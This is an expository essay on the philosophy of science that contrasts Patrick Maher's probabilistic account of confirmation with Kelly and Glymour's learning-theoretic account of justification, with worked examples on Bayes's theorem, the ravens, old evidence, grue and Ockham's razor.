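# Kelly and Glymour versus Maher: Does Probability Capture the Logic of Scientific Justification?

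## The question and the two chapters

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about what justifies a scientific conclusion. Many hold that observations support a theory to some degree, that probability theory measures that degree, and that strong support makes it reasonable to believe the theory. Others ask whether the method scientists used to arrive at the theory reliably leads to the truth, and how much error and backtracking it involves.

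In the textbook *Contemporary Debates in Philosophy of Science*, Hitchcock (2004) posed eight yes–no questions and commissioned a chapter for each answer. Patrick Maher of the University of Illinois argued that probability captures the logic of scientific justification, and Kevin Kelly and Clark Glymour, both of Carnegie Mellon University, argued that it does not.

### One question with two nouns

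Hitchcock designed the format to answer a common complaint about anthologies, that their authors talk past one another. He insisted that each author be a recognized expert and that each pair agree on the exact wording of the question that divided them. This pair's question was "Does probability capture the logic of scientific confirmation or justification?" The "or" is important because each side then took a different noun. Maher called his chapter *Probability Captures the Logic of Scientific Confirmation*. Kelly and Glymour called theirs *Why Probability Does Not Capture the Logic of Scientific Justification*, and the paper also goes by the more exact title *Why Bayesian Confirmation Does Not Capture the Logic of Scientific Justification*.

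Read literally, both titles could be true. Maher concludes that he can define, in terms of probability, a precise relation that resembles the everyday notion of confirmation and is theoretically fruitful, and that "in that sense" probability captures the logic of confirmation. Kelly and Glymour need not deny this. They argue in Hitchcock's volume that confirmation is the wrong sort of thing to serve as an account of justification, however well someone defines it. The two positions conflict only if we add the premise that when evidence confirms a hypothesis, it thereby gives at least a partial justification for believing it. Kelly and Glymour attribute that premise to confirmation theorists in general and reject it, but Maher's stated conclusion does not include it.

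The two chapters appear to respond to their shared question more than to each other. Maher's bibliography lists nothing by Kelly or by Glymour. Kelly and Glymour mention Maher's chapter twice in their introduction, both times in passing, first for his restrictions on the probabilities from which a reasoner may start and then for the range of everyday judgments about evidence that a probabilistic account can unify. They don't dispute any of his theorems in either place. The view they set out to criticize treats probabilities as a person's degrees of belief, whereas Hitchcock introduces Maher's chapter as a different way of understanding confirmation in probabilistic terms. At one point, however, they extend their objection to any notion of confirmation that can be arbitrarily high regardless of how well a method finds the truth. If that objection works, it also applies to Maher's notion, provided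 that he offers it as an account of justification.

### The problem of induction

A difficulty that David Hume made famous in the eighteenth century underlies both chapters. Scientists observe a limited number of things and draw conclusions about things they have not observed, including the future. Maher (2005), in *Confirmation Theory*, starts from the fact that observations never logically imply such conclusions. However many ravens have turned out black, the next could be white without contradiction. The past success of such inferences does not justify them, because relying on it assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is the assumption in need of support. The worry has some historical basis, since Newton's theory of gravitation was about as well confirmed as a theory can be, and later evidence still undermined it.

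A common reply is that evidence can partially support a theory even if it cannot prove it, and that the philosopher's job is to say precisely what partial support is. Karl Popper rejected this reply. He held that scientists test theories and discard those that fail, and that surviving the tests does not justify a theory to any degree. Hitchcock places Kelly and Glymour close to Popper in doubting that data can partially support a general conclusion. Unlike the complete sceptic, they think a method can still deserve trust if it is sure to reach the truth eventually, even though nothing shows when it has done so.

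### Conditional probability and Bayes's theorem

The usual way to make partial support precise uses conditional probability, the probability of one statement given another. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, where E has a probability above zero,

P(H|E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

The probability of "H and E" is also equal to P(E|H) × P(H), the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis multiplied by the probability of the hypothesis. Substituting this into the definition gives Bayes's theorem:

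P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E).

The prior probability, P(H), is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence comes in, and the posterior probability, P(H|E), is its probability afterwards. P(E) is the probability that the hypothesis is true and the evidence occurs, plus the probability that the hypothesis is false and the evidence occurs: P(E) = P(E|H) × P(H) + P(E|not-H) × P(not-H).

Suppose that a bag holds 100 coins, of which 10 have heads on both sides and 90 are ordinary fair coins. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it without inspecting it. Let H be the hypothesis that the coin is two-headed, so that P(H) = 0.1. The coin lands heads. A two-headed coin was certain to do that and a fair coin had an even chance, so P(E) = 1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. The posterior probability of H is therefore 0.1 / 0.55, or about 0.18. If the coin goes on landing heads, the probability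 keeps climbing:

| Heads in a row | Probability that the coin is two-headed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.99 |

A single tail at any point sends the probability to zero. The calculation is still sound, since 0.99 was the right figure for the evidence at the time. But Kelly and Glymour build their case on this sort of collapse. They argue that a high probability does not guarantee anything about how often it will rise and fall in the future, or about whether another method would have gone through fewer reversals.

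Both sides of this debate accept Bayes's theorem, which is mathematics, but they dispute the claims that Bayesians add to it. On the most common version of the view, a rational person has degrees of belief that obey the rules of probability, and replaces P(H) with P(H|E) on learning E. A well-known argument for obeying the rules appeals to betting. Suppose someone believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and to degree 0.6 that it will not, and will pay 60 cents for a ticket on either outcome that returns a dollar if that outcome occurs. That person will buy both tickets for $1.20 and collect exactly one dollar whatever the weather, a certain loss of 20 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, accepted that obeying the rules avoids this absurdity, but observed that there are other ways to avoid it, such as declining some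 of the bets. By 2004 he and Kelly had replied more bluntly that nobody ever thought the purpose of scientific method was to avoid sure losses.

### Two meanings of "confirm"

Even among those who use probability, "confirm" has two meanings. Evidence incrementally confirms a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability. It absolutely confirms a hypothesis if the resulting probability is above some threshold of at least one half.

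In the bag of coins example, a single toss can confirm one hypothesis incrementally and another absolutely. After one toss lands heads, the probability that the coin is two-headed rises from 0.10 to 0.18, and the probability that it is fair falls from 0.90 to 0.82. The toss incrementally confirms that the coin is two-headed, although that remains improbable. With a threshold of one half, it also absolutely confirms that the coin is fair, even though it made that hypothesis less probable. The two-headed hypothesis is confirmed in both senses only after four heads in a row.

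Good philosophers have confused absolute and incremental confirmation. Maher finds this mistake in Carl Hempel's 1945 study, the most influential early work on the subject. Hempel held that a black raven confirms "all ravens are black", which is plausible only in the incremental sense, since one bird cannot make a claim about all ravens probable. He also held that a single piece of evidence never confirms two hypotheses that contradict each other. This is true of absolute confirmation, because two incompatible hypotheses cannot both have a probability above one half, but it is false of incremental confirmation. Before two tosses of a fair coin, "heads then tails" and "heads then heads" each have a probability of 1/4. If the first toss lands heads, both probabilities rise to 1/2, so the same evidence incrementally confirms both hypotheses.

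Neither definition exactly matches ordinary speech. In the absolute sense, rain outside confirms that triangles have three sides, because the probability of that statement is always one, but nobody would call the rain confirmation. One head incrementally confirms that a fair coin will land heads a thousand times in a row, though nobody would say that hypothesis had been confirmed. Maher grants this, and suggests that the everyday concept probably includes both ideas and that each is simple and important enough to study by itself. His 2004 chapter is about incremental confirmation. Kelly and Glymour also define confirmation as a rise in probability, but much of their argument relies on the fact that a high probability may not last, which is a point about absolute confirmation.

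Saying how much a piece of evidence confirms a hypothesis also requires choosing a measure. Kelly and Glymour mention the difference between posterior and prior, which for one toss of the unknown coin is about 0.08. Other theorists divide the posterior by the prior, which gives about 1.8, or divide P(E|H) by P(E|not-H), which gives 2. These measures can rank the same evidence differently, and Maher says the choice among them is still debated.

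### Carnap's heirs and the learning theorists

Maher's approach descends from Rudolf Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Carnap wanted an inductive logic, a theory of partial support to stand beside the deductive logic of proof. In such a theory, the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence is a logical relation between statements and does not depend on what anyone believes. Glymour credits the book with making probability the dominant approach to confirmation, and reports that Hilary Putnam compared Carnap's achievement with that of Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern deductive logic. Most later writers kept Carnap's mathematics but dropped his interpretation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction*, today's Bayesian confirmation theory is largely the result of replacing Carnap's logical probabilities with degrees of belief.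 Maher kept the logical interpretation. He points out that if someone challenges the claim that a theory is probable given the evidence, one has to answer by citing the evidence, not by proving that one believes the theory strongly.

Formal learning theory, the mathematical study of which questions a method can answer from a growing body of data, began in the 1960s with Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold. In papers from 1965, each studied procedures that may change their answer a finite number of times before settling on the right one. Gold later asked which kinds of language a learner could identify this way from example sentences. Although Putnam praised Carnap, he also used considerations about learning to argue that Carnap's programme could not succeed.

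Kelly became one of the main advocates of learning theory in philosophy. In *Learning Theory and the Philosophy of Science* (1997), he, Oliver Schulte and Cory Juhl compared it with the standard approaches to induction. On his university web page, Kelly traces his outlook to a common idea in theoretical computer science, that a procedure is justified by a proof that no other procedure could do better. A sorting program is not defective because it takes time to run, if every possible program would take at least as long. Kelly views the fallibility of science in the same way. If no possible method could find the truth without sometimes reversing itself, then a scientist's reversing an opinion is not in itself bad reasoning.

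Glymour had worked on confirmation theory himself before he came to this position. His 1980 essay criticized Bayesians for failing to explain how scientists actually argue. He wrote that Copernicus, Newton, Kepler and Einstein gave no probabilistic arguments for their theories, and that a Bayesian who assigns these scientists suitable degrees of belief after the fact can make almost any inference look rational without explaining why it should persuade anyone else. He also raised more technical problems, such as how evidence that scientists already know can support a new theory. But he then still thought that philosophy needed a theory of confirmation, and he offered his own, in which scientists use some parts of a theory to derive instances of other parts from the data.

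Glymour and Kelly were publishing together by 1992, and their 2004 chapter is more radical than anything in the essay. It opens with a list of standard complaints against Bayesianism, including Glymour's own point about Newton and Einstein, then sets them aside with the remark that "our objection, however, is different from all of the above." A better theory of confirmation would no longer satisfy Glymour, because he and Kelly now deny that confirmation of any kind explains justification. Others had similar ideas. In *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Norton describes the idea that notions of inductive support merely serve whatever methods reliably lead to the truth as one of the broadest challenges to the Bayesian view.

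### What "capturing" a logic means

The philosopher Petri Ylikoski reviewed *Contemporary Debates in Philosophy of Science* (2004) for the journal *Science Studies*. He thought that whether probability captures the logic of confirmation depends on what "capturing" means, and that Maher had not explained this well enough. He found Kelly and Glymour "much better in this respect", though he warned that students would need some technical competence to follow them. He called Maher's presentation elegant but complained that Maher had devoted twelve pages to formal proofs and had not discussed what makes a theory of confirmation fruitful. He predicted that readers new to this style of philosophy would wonder what the theorems had to do with knowledge.

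Maher gave a fuller answer in his encyclopedia article a year later. He was practising what Carnap called explication, the replacement of a vague concept with a precise one, and he judged the replacement by its similarity to the original, its fruitfulness and its simplicity. As an example of fruitfulness, he pointed out that proving a theorem about the precise concept can reveal conditions that people overlook when they rely on the vague one. This partly answers Ylikoski's complaint, because it explains what we gain from a precise concept of confirmation. But it doesn't explain why a scientist who wants true theories should care whether a theory is confirmed in that sense.

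Kelly and Glymour can be more definite because they begin with a purpose. They say that the most characteristic of science's many aims is to find true answers to questions about nature, and that an account captures justification only if it reflects how well a method serves that aim. But it is also sensible to ask how strongly today's evidence favours one theory over another, so they have to persuade anyone who asks this either that their standard answers the question or that it is the wrong question to ask.

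## Maher's case: confirmation as a relation of probability

Maher applies Carnap's method of explication to incremental confirmation. The everyday notion (the "explicandum", in Carnap's terms) is hard to reason with because most of the probabilities involved have no exact value. Maher therefore defines a precise counterpart (the "explicatum"), proves theorems about it, and compares them with people's ordinary judgments.

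Let p be a function that assigns a number to a hypothesis H given evidence E, and that obeys the laws of probability. Maher's definition is then:

E confirms H given D if and only if p(H|E and D) > p(H|D).

D is the background evidence, the information people take for granted when they judge whether E supports H, and changing it can change their judgment. Suppose a coin lands heads on its first toss. This confirms (and in fact proves) that the coin is two-headed given that both sides are the same, but it does not confirm that hypothesis given that the coin is an ordinary one.

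Maher recounts in *Explication Defended* (2007) that he gave a definition of this kind in his chapter for Hitchcock, argued that it agrees with ordinary judgement in other cases, and then applied it to a dispute about black ravens. He works through a series of such results in his encyclopedia article.

### Predictions and analogies

Scientists usually take a theory to gain support when something it predicts turns out to be true. In Maher's terms, if H and D together logically imply E, then E should confirm H given D. The proof is short. Since H makes E certain, p(E|H and D) = 1, and Bayes's theorem reduces to

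p(H|E and D) = p(H|D) / p(E|D).

Dividing by a number below one gives a larger number, so the probability of H rises. The proof fails if E was already certain or H already had a probability of zero or one. Maher offers these easily overlooked exceptions as an example of fruitfulness.

The same equation shows that a correct prediction supports a hypothesis more when the predicted result was less likely. If a hypothesis has a probability of 0.1, correctly predicting a result that had a probability of 0.5 raises it to 0.2, while correctly predicting one that had a probability of 0.2 raises it to 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) uses this to explain why scientists value varied evidence. Finding a gene in both tigers and elephants supports "all mammals carry this gene" more than finding it in tigers and lions does, because such different animals were less likely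 to share it.

Reasoning by analogy is a harder test. If one mushroom is poisonous, learning that another has the same colour should raise the probability that it is poisonous too, even if the two differ in size. Carnap's functions from 1950 and 1952 give this result when no difference is known, but fail when one is. Carnap noticed this and spent years looking for better functions. For cases with two properties, Maher derived a class of functions from more basic assumptions and argued that they handle analogy correctly. In 2005 he said that nobody yet had an adequate function for more than two properties. He also used his class to work out when observed cases support a prediction about unobserved ones, even for contrived predicates such as Nelson Goodman's "grue".

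Eagle (2023), who defends a similar account of support, holds that it can reconstruct many accepted rules of scientific method. These successes give Maher a reason to trust his definition where ordinary judgement is divided.

### Why a black raven may not confirm that all ravens are black

The French philosopher Jean Nicod held that anything that is both F and G confirms the generalization "all F are G". By this principle, a black raven always confirms "all ravens are black". Maher proves that the precise version of this principle is false.

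The statistician I. J. Good had already shown how it can fail when we know something about the population. Suppose we know that we live in one of two worlds. The all-black world has 100 black ravens, no other ravens and a million other birds. The mixed world has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. Each world has a probability of 0.5. Someone then draws a bird at random, and it is a black raven. The probability of this was 100/1,000,100, or about 0.0001, in the all-black world, and 1,000/1,001,001, or about 0.001, in the mixed world. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that all ravens are black falls to

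(0.0001 × 0.5) / (0.0001 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 0.5) ≈ 0.09.

The first step in the discovery, learning that the bird is a raven, lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.0909, because ravens are about ten times as common in the mixed world. The second step, learning that the raven is black, raises it only to 0.0910. Maher suspects that Nicod's principle seems plausible because people confuse it with the claim that, given that something is a raven, finding it to be black confirms that all ravens are black. That claim concerns only the second step, and it is true, with the usual exceptions, because it is a case of successful prediction.

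Hempel answered examples like Good's by restricting the principle to cases with no background evidence. Good replied in 1968 that the principle fails even then. Without any evidence, he argued, it is improbable that ravens exist. If there are none, "all ravens are black" is true by the standard rules of logic, since there is no raven to make it false. The generalization therefore starts out probable. But if ravens do exist, they probably come in several colours, so finding a black one makes it more likely that there is also a raven of another colour.

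Hempel and Good both relied on intuition. Maher modelled the absence of background evidence by letting D be a logical truth, and proved that for some functions in his class a black raven does not confirm the generalization. The reason is the one Good gave. In realistic conditions black ravens usually do count in favour of "all ravens are black", and Maher's proof doesn't rule this out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they count in its favour if neither the number of ravens nor the number of other black things depends on whether all ravens are black. Good's example doesn't meet this condition, because one of his worlds has ten times as many ravens as the other.

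The result also bears on Hempel's ravens paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so Nicod's principle implies that a white shoe confirms that all ravens are black. Hempel accepted this conclusion. Maher rejects Nicod's principle but finds that a white shoe can still confirm the generalization, because the object might have been a non-black raven and turned out not to be one. Observing it also makes the next object slightly less likely to be a non-black raven.

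### The defence of explication

P. F. Strawson objected that explication changes the subject, because defining a different concept doesn't help someone who is puzzled about an ordinary one. Carnap compared ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many jobs but cruder than a special tool, and remarked that nobody blames a bacteriologist for using a finer instrument. Maher considers this reply inadequate because a philosopher's problem is often about the ordinary concept itself, while the bacteriologist's problem was not about the pocketknife.

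Maher uses the raven case to give a better answer. Trying to state Nicod's principle precisely shows that it was incomplete, because Nicod had not mentioned background evidence. Since the precise concept of confirmation agrees with the ordinary one elsewhere, what it implies about the disputed case is some evidence about the ordinary concept. Once there is a proof, we can translate it back into everyday language and see whether it still convinces us, as Good's reasoning does. Maher also answers Giovanni Boniolo's complaint that a philosopher's definitions may be wrong. A stipulated definition of the new concept can't be wrong, although the new concept may be too unlike the old one to be useful.

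This is a good defence of explication as a way to find out what we mean by "confirms". At each stage, however, the final test is whether the result agrees with ordinary judgement. The method can show that one judgement conflicts with others, as it did with Nicod's, but it cannot independently check all of them together.

### Why not degrees of belief?

The theorem about predictions holds for any function that obeys the laws of probability, whatever its numbers represent. Maher thinks they should represent inductive probability, a sense of "probable" that he finds in ordinary English. Suppose that a coin about to be tossed has either two heads or two tails. The inductive probability of heads is 1/2, because the evidence favours neither outcome, but the physical probability is either 0 or 1, depending on which kind of coin it is. Physical probability is no use for confirming theories, since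 a theory of gravitation is not something that turns out true in some trials and false in others.

Maher also does not identify inductive probability with anyone's degree of belief, since defending a claim about inductive probability takes evidence. People who call a theory probable express their own confidence, but they are not necessarily talking about that confidence. Even a rational degree of belief may differ from inductive probability. If a mind reader offers a reward for believing a theory, it might be rational to believe it strongly even though the evidence for it is poor. Maher concludes that an inductive probability depends only on the hypothesis and the evidence, and is in that sense logical.

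Maher's 2004 chapter used the term "justified degree of belief". In *Explication of Inductive Probability*, Maher (2010) wrote that he would now replace it with "inductive probability". The older term leaves him more open to Kelly and Glymour's criticism, because a rise in justified degree of belief sounds like a gain in justification, which they deny that confirmation provides. With the newer term he claims less, but he has more to explain about why a scientist should believe what is inductively probable.

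Frank Ramsey doubted that such logical probabilities exist, arguing that people disagree about their values even in the simplest cases. Maher replies that if people know only that a ball is white or black, almost all of them give a probability of 1/2 that it is white. Ramsey's example was the probability that one thing is red given that another is red. Nobody can put a number on this, and Maher takes that as agreement that it has no exact value.

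He gives a similar answer to the paradoxes of indifference, in which treating alternatives as equally probable leads to conflicting results. Suppose all we know about a cube is that its sides are at most two centimetres long. If every length is equally probable, the probability that the sides are at most one centimetre is 1/2. If every volume is equally probable, it is 1/8. Maher says that where two such choices are equally natural, the inductive probability has no numerical value. This reply is consistent, but it means that many probabilities scientists might want have no numerical value either.

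### Old evidence

Einstein argued for general relativity in 1915 by showing that it explained a peculiarity in the orbit of Mercury that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Glymour pointed out in 1980 that a Bayesian has trouble saying how this could support the theory. If scientists are already certain of the evidence E, then P(E) = 1 and P(E|H) = 1, so Bayes's theorem gives

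P(H|E) = 1 × P(H) / 1 = P(H).

The evidence does not change the probability. Yet Copernicus, Newton and Einstein all argued from facts that people knew before their theories existed.

Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, distinguishes two questions. The first is why we still call Mercury's orbit good evidence for relativity, now that we know both. He thinks this is probably because the orbit would raise our confidence if we did not already know about it. The second is how the orbit could have raised Einstein's actual confidence in 1915. Garber answers that Einstein learned that his theory implied the old observation.

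Standard Bayesian theory cannot represent this discovery, because it requires a rational person to be certain of every logical truth from the start. Garber relaxes the requirement by treating "H implies E" as a single statement that a scientist may be unsure of. The table gives the probabilities from his numerical example, in which the scientist is already certain of E.

| | H implies E | H does not imply E |
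|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| H is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

At first H has a probability of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. When the scientist discovers that H implies E, only the middle column remains possible, and the probability of H becomes 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

Garber proves that assignments like this exist and are consistent, so a Bayesian can allow old evidence to matter. But other consistent assignments give the opposite result. If the four numbers were 0.1 and 0.3 in the top row and 0.3 and 0.3 in the bottom row, the same discovery would lower the probability of H from 0.4 to 0.25. Garber accepts that only historical research could show whether the scientists in question had suitable degrees of belief. Glymour responded that the structural connection between theory and evidence is the interesting thing, and that the change in belief is a by-product. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of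 Philosophy, John Earman also pressed the complaint that Garber changes the subject, since Mercury's orbit, not a discovery about logic, confirmed Einstein's theory.

Maher's version largely escapes the problem. His definition compares the probability of H given D with its probability given D and E, and he notes that D need not be anybody's actual evidence. We can let E be Mercury's orbit and D be everything else that astronomers knew in 1915. Provided that p(E|D) is below one, the orbit confirms the theory, however familiar it becomes. Maher uses this example in his encyclopedia article. He doesn't explain the change in Einstein's confidence, which his definition isn't meant to describe.

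The remaining difficulty is how to choose D, since the definition gives a clear answer for each choice but no rule for choosing. If D includes the astronomers' records of Mercury's positions, E may follow from D and so confirm nothing. But if D leaves out too much, it no longer describes the situation in which scientists judged the theory.

### What fixes the numbers

The laws of probability alone rarely determine how probable a hypothesis is on given evidence. Carnap added further assumptions, for example that it makes no difference in what order we examine the individuals. From these he derived a rule for the probability that the next individual has a certain property, when k of the n individuals observed so far have had it:

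(k + λγ) / (n + λ).

Here γ is the probability of the property before any observations, and λ determines how slowly observations change it. Take γ = 1/2 and λ = 2. Before any trials the probability of success is (0 + 1) / (0 + 2) = 0.5. After eight successes in ten trials it is (8 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 0.75, a compromise between the starting value and the observed frequency of 0.8. Other values of λ give different answers from the same ten trials:

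| λ | Probability of success on the next trial |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 |

Carnap tried various values on examples and decided that λ should be 1 or 2. Maher argues for 2. When γ is 1/2, he finds it natural to treat every possible physical probability of success, from 0 to 1, as equally likely at the start. It follows that after n successes in n trials the probability of another is (n + 1) / (n + 2), and Carnap's rule gives this value only if λ = 2. The derivation spreads probability evenly in the way that caused trouble with the cube, so its strength depends on whether we share Maher's view of what is natural.

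Another awkward consequence of the rule is that a law about infinitely many individuals has a probability of zero, however many favourable cases we observe, so evidence cannot raise it. After ten successes in a row with λ = 2, the probability that the next ten trials will all succeed is 11/21, or about 0.52. For the next thousand it is 11/1,011, or about 0.01, and it approaches zero as the number of trials grows. Maher replies that Carnap's system can be modified in several ways to avoid this result, and he isn't sure that it is a defect. He accepts that Carnap's functions cover only very simple situations, but points out that Bayesian statisticians have built models for many realistic ones.

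Maher answers the charge that the choice of λ is arbitrary by saying that he chose it to match inductive probability. He adds that the function would be logical in Carnap's sense even if the choice were arbitrary, because its values follow from its definition and not from facts about the world. The second point is correct, but it is equally true of a function with λ = 1,000, so only the match with ordinary judgement favours λ = 2.

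Maher's argument that inductive probabilities exist relies on ordinary judgement too. Competent speakers generally use their language correctly, so if nearly all of them agree that the white-or-black ball has a probability of 1/2 of being white, that is good reason to think the sentence true. This is a plausible argument about the meaning of "probability", but people can use a word correctly without its being a good guide to the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains theorems on which false hypotheses very probably end up with probabilities near zero, but Maher's defence of explication does not appeal to them. A community whose word for "probable" followed the rule with λ = 1,000 would hardly change its expectations after ten trials, yet its members would use their word correctly. Maher could rightly say that they have a different concept from ours, but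 someone who wants true beliefs would still need a reason to follow our concept rather than theirs.

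## Kelly and Glymour's case: justification as reliable and efficient truth-finding

Kelly and Glymour judge a method by how well it finds true answers. They ask which methods of drawing conclusions from data are sure to reach the truth, and which of those require the fewest changes of mind. On their view, a belief is justified if it comes from such a method, whatever probability the evidence gives it. Their 2004 chapter contains an early version of the argument. Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, describes the chapter as a first attempt to extend the idea to inferring causes, and he and his colleagues made it more precise in later papers.

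### Questions, methods and convergence

Schulte (2001) defines the basic terms in *Means-Ends Epistemology*. A data stream is an endless sequence of observations, such as the colours of emeralds in the order people examine them. Background knowledge, K, is the set of data streams that the inquirer considers possible. An empirical question sorts these streams into mutually exclusive answers. A method takes any finite run of observations and either returns an answer or suspends judgement.

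A method M converges to the truth in a world w if, from some stage on, it always returns the answer that is true in w. It is logically reliable if it does this in every world that K allows:

for every w in K there is a stage n such that, for every m ≥ n, M(first m observations in w) = the true answer in w.

The stage n can differ from world to world, and nothing signals when science has reached it (Schulte quotes William James's phrase "no bell tolls").

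The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) applies this standard to two ornithologists who want to know whether all ravens are black. The bold one says "yes" after the first black raven and changes to "no" if a raven of another colour turns up. The sceptical one also says "no" if a raven of another colour turns up, but otherwise never answers. The bold ornithologist ends up with the truth in every possible world, while the sceptic, by refusing to generalize, never does if all ravens are black. Learning theorists object only to this failure, and agree with the sceptic that the next raven could always be white.

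The guarantee depends on the background knowledge. If a white raven existed but was never seen, the bold ornithologist would be wrong forever. Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, doubts that scientists often know enough to have such a guarantee. He also points out that no method can reliably choose between two theories that agree about every possible observation. Kelly accepts this and says that in such cases we can hope only for a theory that fits the observations.

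### How hard a question is

Some questions are harder than others in the sense that even the best method can promise less.

| Grade | Example | What a good method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Decidable with certainty | Is any of the first 100 emeralds blue? | The right answer after 100 observations, with no retractions |
| Verifiable | Does a certain particle exist, if experiments would eventually detect it? | Start with "no" and retract at most once; a "yes" is final |
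| Refutable | Are all ravens black? | Start with "yes" and retract at most once; a "no" is final |
| Decidable with a bounded number of retractions | Will a machine emit exactly one particle? | Start with "no", change to "yes" after one particle and back to "no" after two |
| Decidable only in the limit | Are all but finitely many swans white, or all but finitely many black? | The right answer eventually, with no limit on the number of retractions |

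The swans show how this approach differs from Popper's. Any finite collection of swans fits both hypotheses, since the white ones or the black ones could be the exceptions. Someone who keeps a hypothesis until the data refute it could therefore keep a false one forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a method that switches to the other hypothesis whenever more than 70% of the swans so far have the other colour. This works because the exceptions eventually run out and the true colour comes to dominate the sample. But no reliable method can limit the number of reversals in advance. Suppose that only white swans appear until the method returns "white", then only black ones until it returns "black", and so on. This can happen any number of times before the colour stops changing.

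A small change can make a question impossible to answer reliably. Suppose a machine may emit any finite number of particles, or may go on emitting them forever, and we want to know how many it will emit. Whenever a method returns the number seen so far, another particle could appear. If this keeps happening, the true answer is "infinitely many", but the method never settles on it.

These grades add detail to Kelly's comparison with computer programs, in which the standard is that no other procedure could do better. Logical reliability corresponds to giving the correct output for every input, and the number of retractions is the main counterpart of the number of steps a program takes.

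### Green and grue emeralds

Reliability alone hardly restricts what scientists may believe today. An ornithologist could insist that some ravens are not black until she has seen a thousand black ones, then adopt the bold method, and still be sure of reaching the truth. Wesley Salmon concluded from cases like this that we need separate rules of inductive reasoning for the short run. Schulte and Kelly instead add the goal of reaching the truth efficiently.

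Schulte's example adapts Goodman's "grue" riddle. Let grue(t) be the hypothesis that every emerald examined before the t-th is green and that the t-th and all later ones are blue. Suppose we know that either all emeralds are green or grue(t) is true for some t. If the first five emeralds examined are green, all emeralds may be green, but grue(6), grue(7) and so on also remain possible.

Anna and Ben use different methods. Anna says "all green" until she sees a blue emerald, and then names the correct grue hypothesis. Ben starts with grue(6). If the sixth emerald is green, he switches to "all green" and follows Anna's method from then on.

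| What is true | Anna's retractions | Ben's retractions |
|---|---|---|
| All green | 0 | 1 |
| grue(3) | 1 | 1 |
| grue(6) | 1 | 0 |
| grue(20) | 1 | 2 |
| Worst case | 1 | 2 |

Ben wins if he guessed right. But he risks two retractions, while Anna never risks more than one. Any reliable method that returns a grue hypothesis when all the emeralds so far are green carries the same risk as Ben's. If the emeralds stay green, the person using it must eventually switch to "all green" to be right in the all-green world. A blue emerald can then force a second retraction. Someone who waited before saying "all green" would retract no more than Anna, but Schulte also values speed, and Anna is faster.

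This argument doesn't depend on "green" being a more natural word than "grue", because translating the hypotheses into another vocabulary doesn't change which sequences of observations are possible or when a person gives up an answer. "All green" is special because it is the only hypothesis on the list that no run of green emeralds, however long, would refute.

Which guess is efficient depends on the list of candidate hypotheses. If the only candidates were "all green" and grue(6), each starting guess would risk one retraction, so the argument would favour neither. If the candidates were instead grue(6) and hypotheses on which emeralds turn blue at the sixth and later turn green again, grue(6) would be the efficient guess after five green emeralds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the analysis does recommend grue in some versions of the riddle. So we can use Kelly and Glymour's approach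 to choose what to infer only after we have decided which worlds are possible.

### Counting effects

Kelly generalizes the emerald argument into a defence of Ockham's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest answer compatible with the data. He defines an effect as something that never appears if it does not exist, but may take arbitrarily long to appear if it does. In *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity* (2007), he illustrates this with fitting a curve to measurements. A horizontal line may fit all the measurements so far even though the true line is slightly tilted. More precise measurements eventually reveal the tilt, which is a first effect, and still more precise ones may reveal that the line is curved. A law is more complex if it implies more effects.

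The simplest version is a machine that emits an unknown but finite number of particles at irregular intervals. Someone who follows Ockham's razor says that the total is the number seen so far. If the total is three, they say zero, then one, two and three, and retract at most three times.

Now suppose that someone says "one" before any particle has appeared. If a long time passes without a particle, they must eventually retract this and say "zero", or they would never be right about a machine that emits nothing. Then a first particle appears, and they change to "one". After they have settled on that answer, a second appears, and they change to "two". When a third appears later, they change to "three", their fourth retraction. Mayo-Wilson and Kelly (2010), in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, show more generally that if the truth has n effects, someone who jumps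 ahead can face n + 1 retractions, while someone who takes the answers in order of complexity faces at most n.

Guessing early can also help. If the first particle had appeared at once, the guesser would have gone from one to two to three, with only two retractions. So Kelly cannot show that the razor does better in every world. He also cannot compare worst cases over all worlds, because the number of particles has no limit, so every method's worst case is infinite. Instead, he compares worst cases among worlds with the same number of effects, much as computer scientists compare running times on inputs of the same length.

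Using that comparison, Kelly proves that a reliable method is efficient if and only if it meets two conditions. It never returns an answer other than the simplest one that fits the data, and it never drops that answer while it remains the simplest. He judges efficiency by false answers, retractions and how late the retractions come. Anyone who breaks either condition, even if they have broken one before, could have had a better worst case for every possible number of effects by following both from then on.

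The razor also implies when scientists should wait. Suppose the machine emits two kinds of particle and we can hear another particle rattling inside. If we guess its kind, we might have to retract the guess, a risk we would avoid by suspending judgement.

### Worst cases and probabilities

Kelly's theorem does not show that simple theories are more probable. He compares Ockham's razor to a resident of a small town who directs every lost driver to the same highway entrance. Her advice saves them U-turns even though she does not know where any of them lives.

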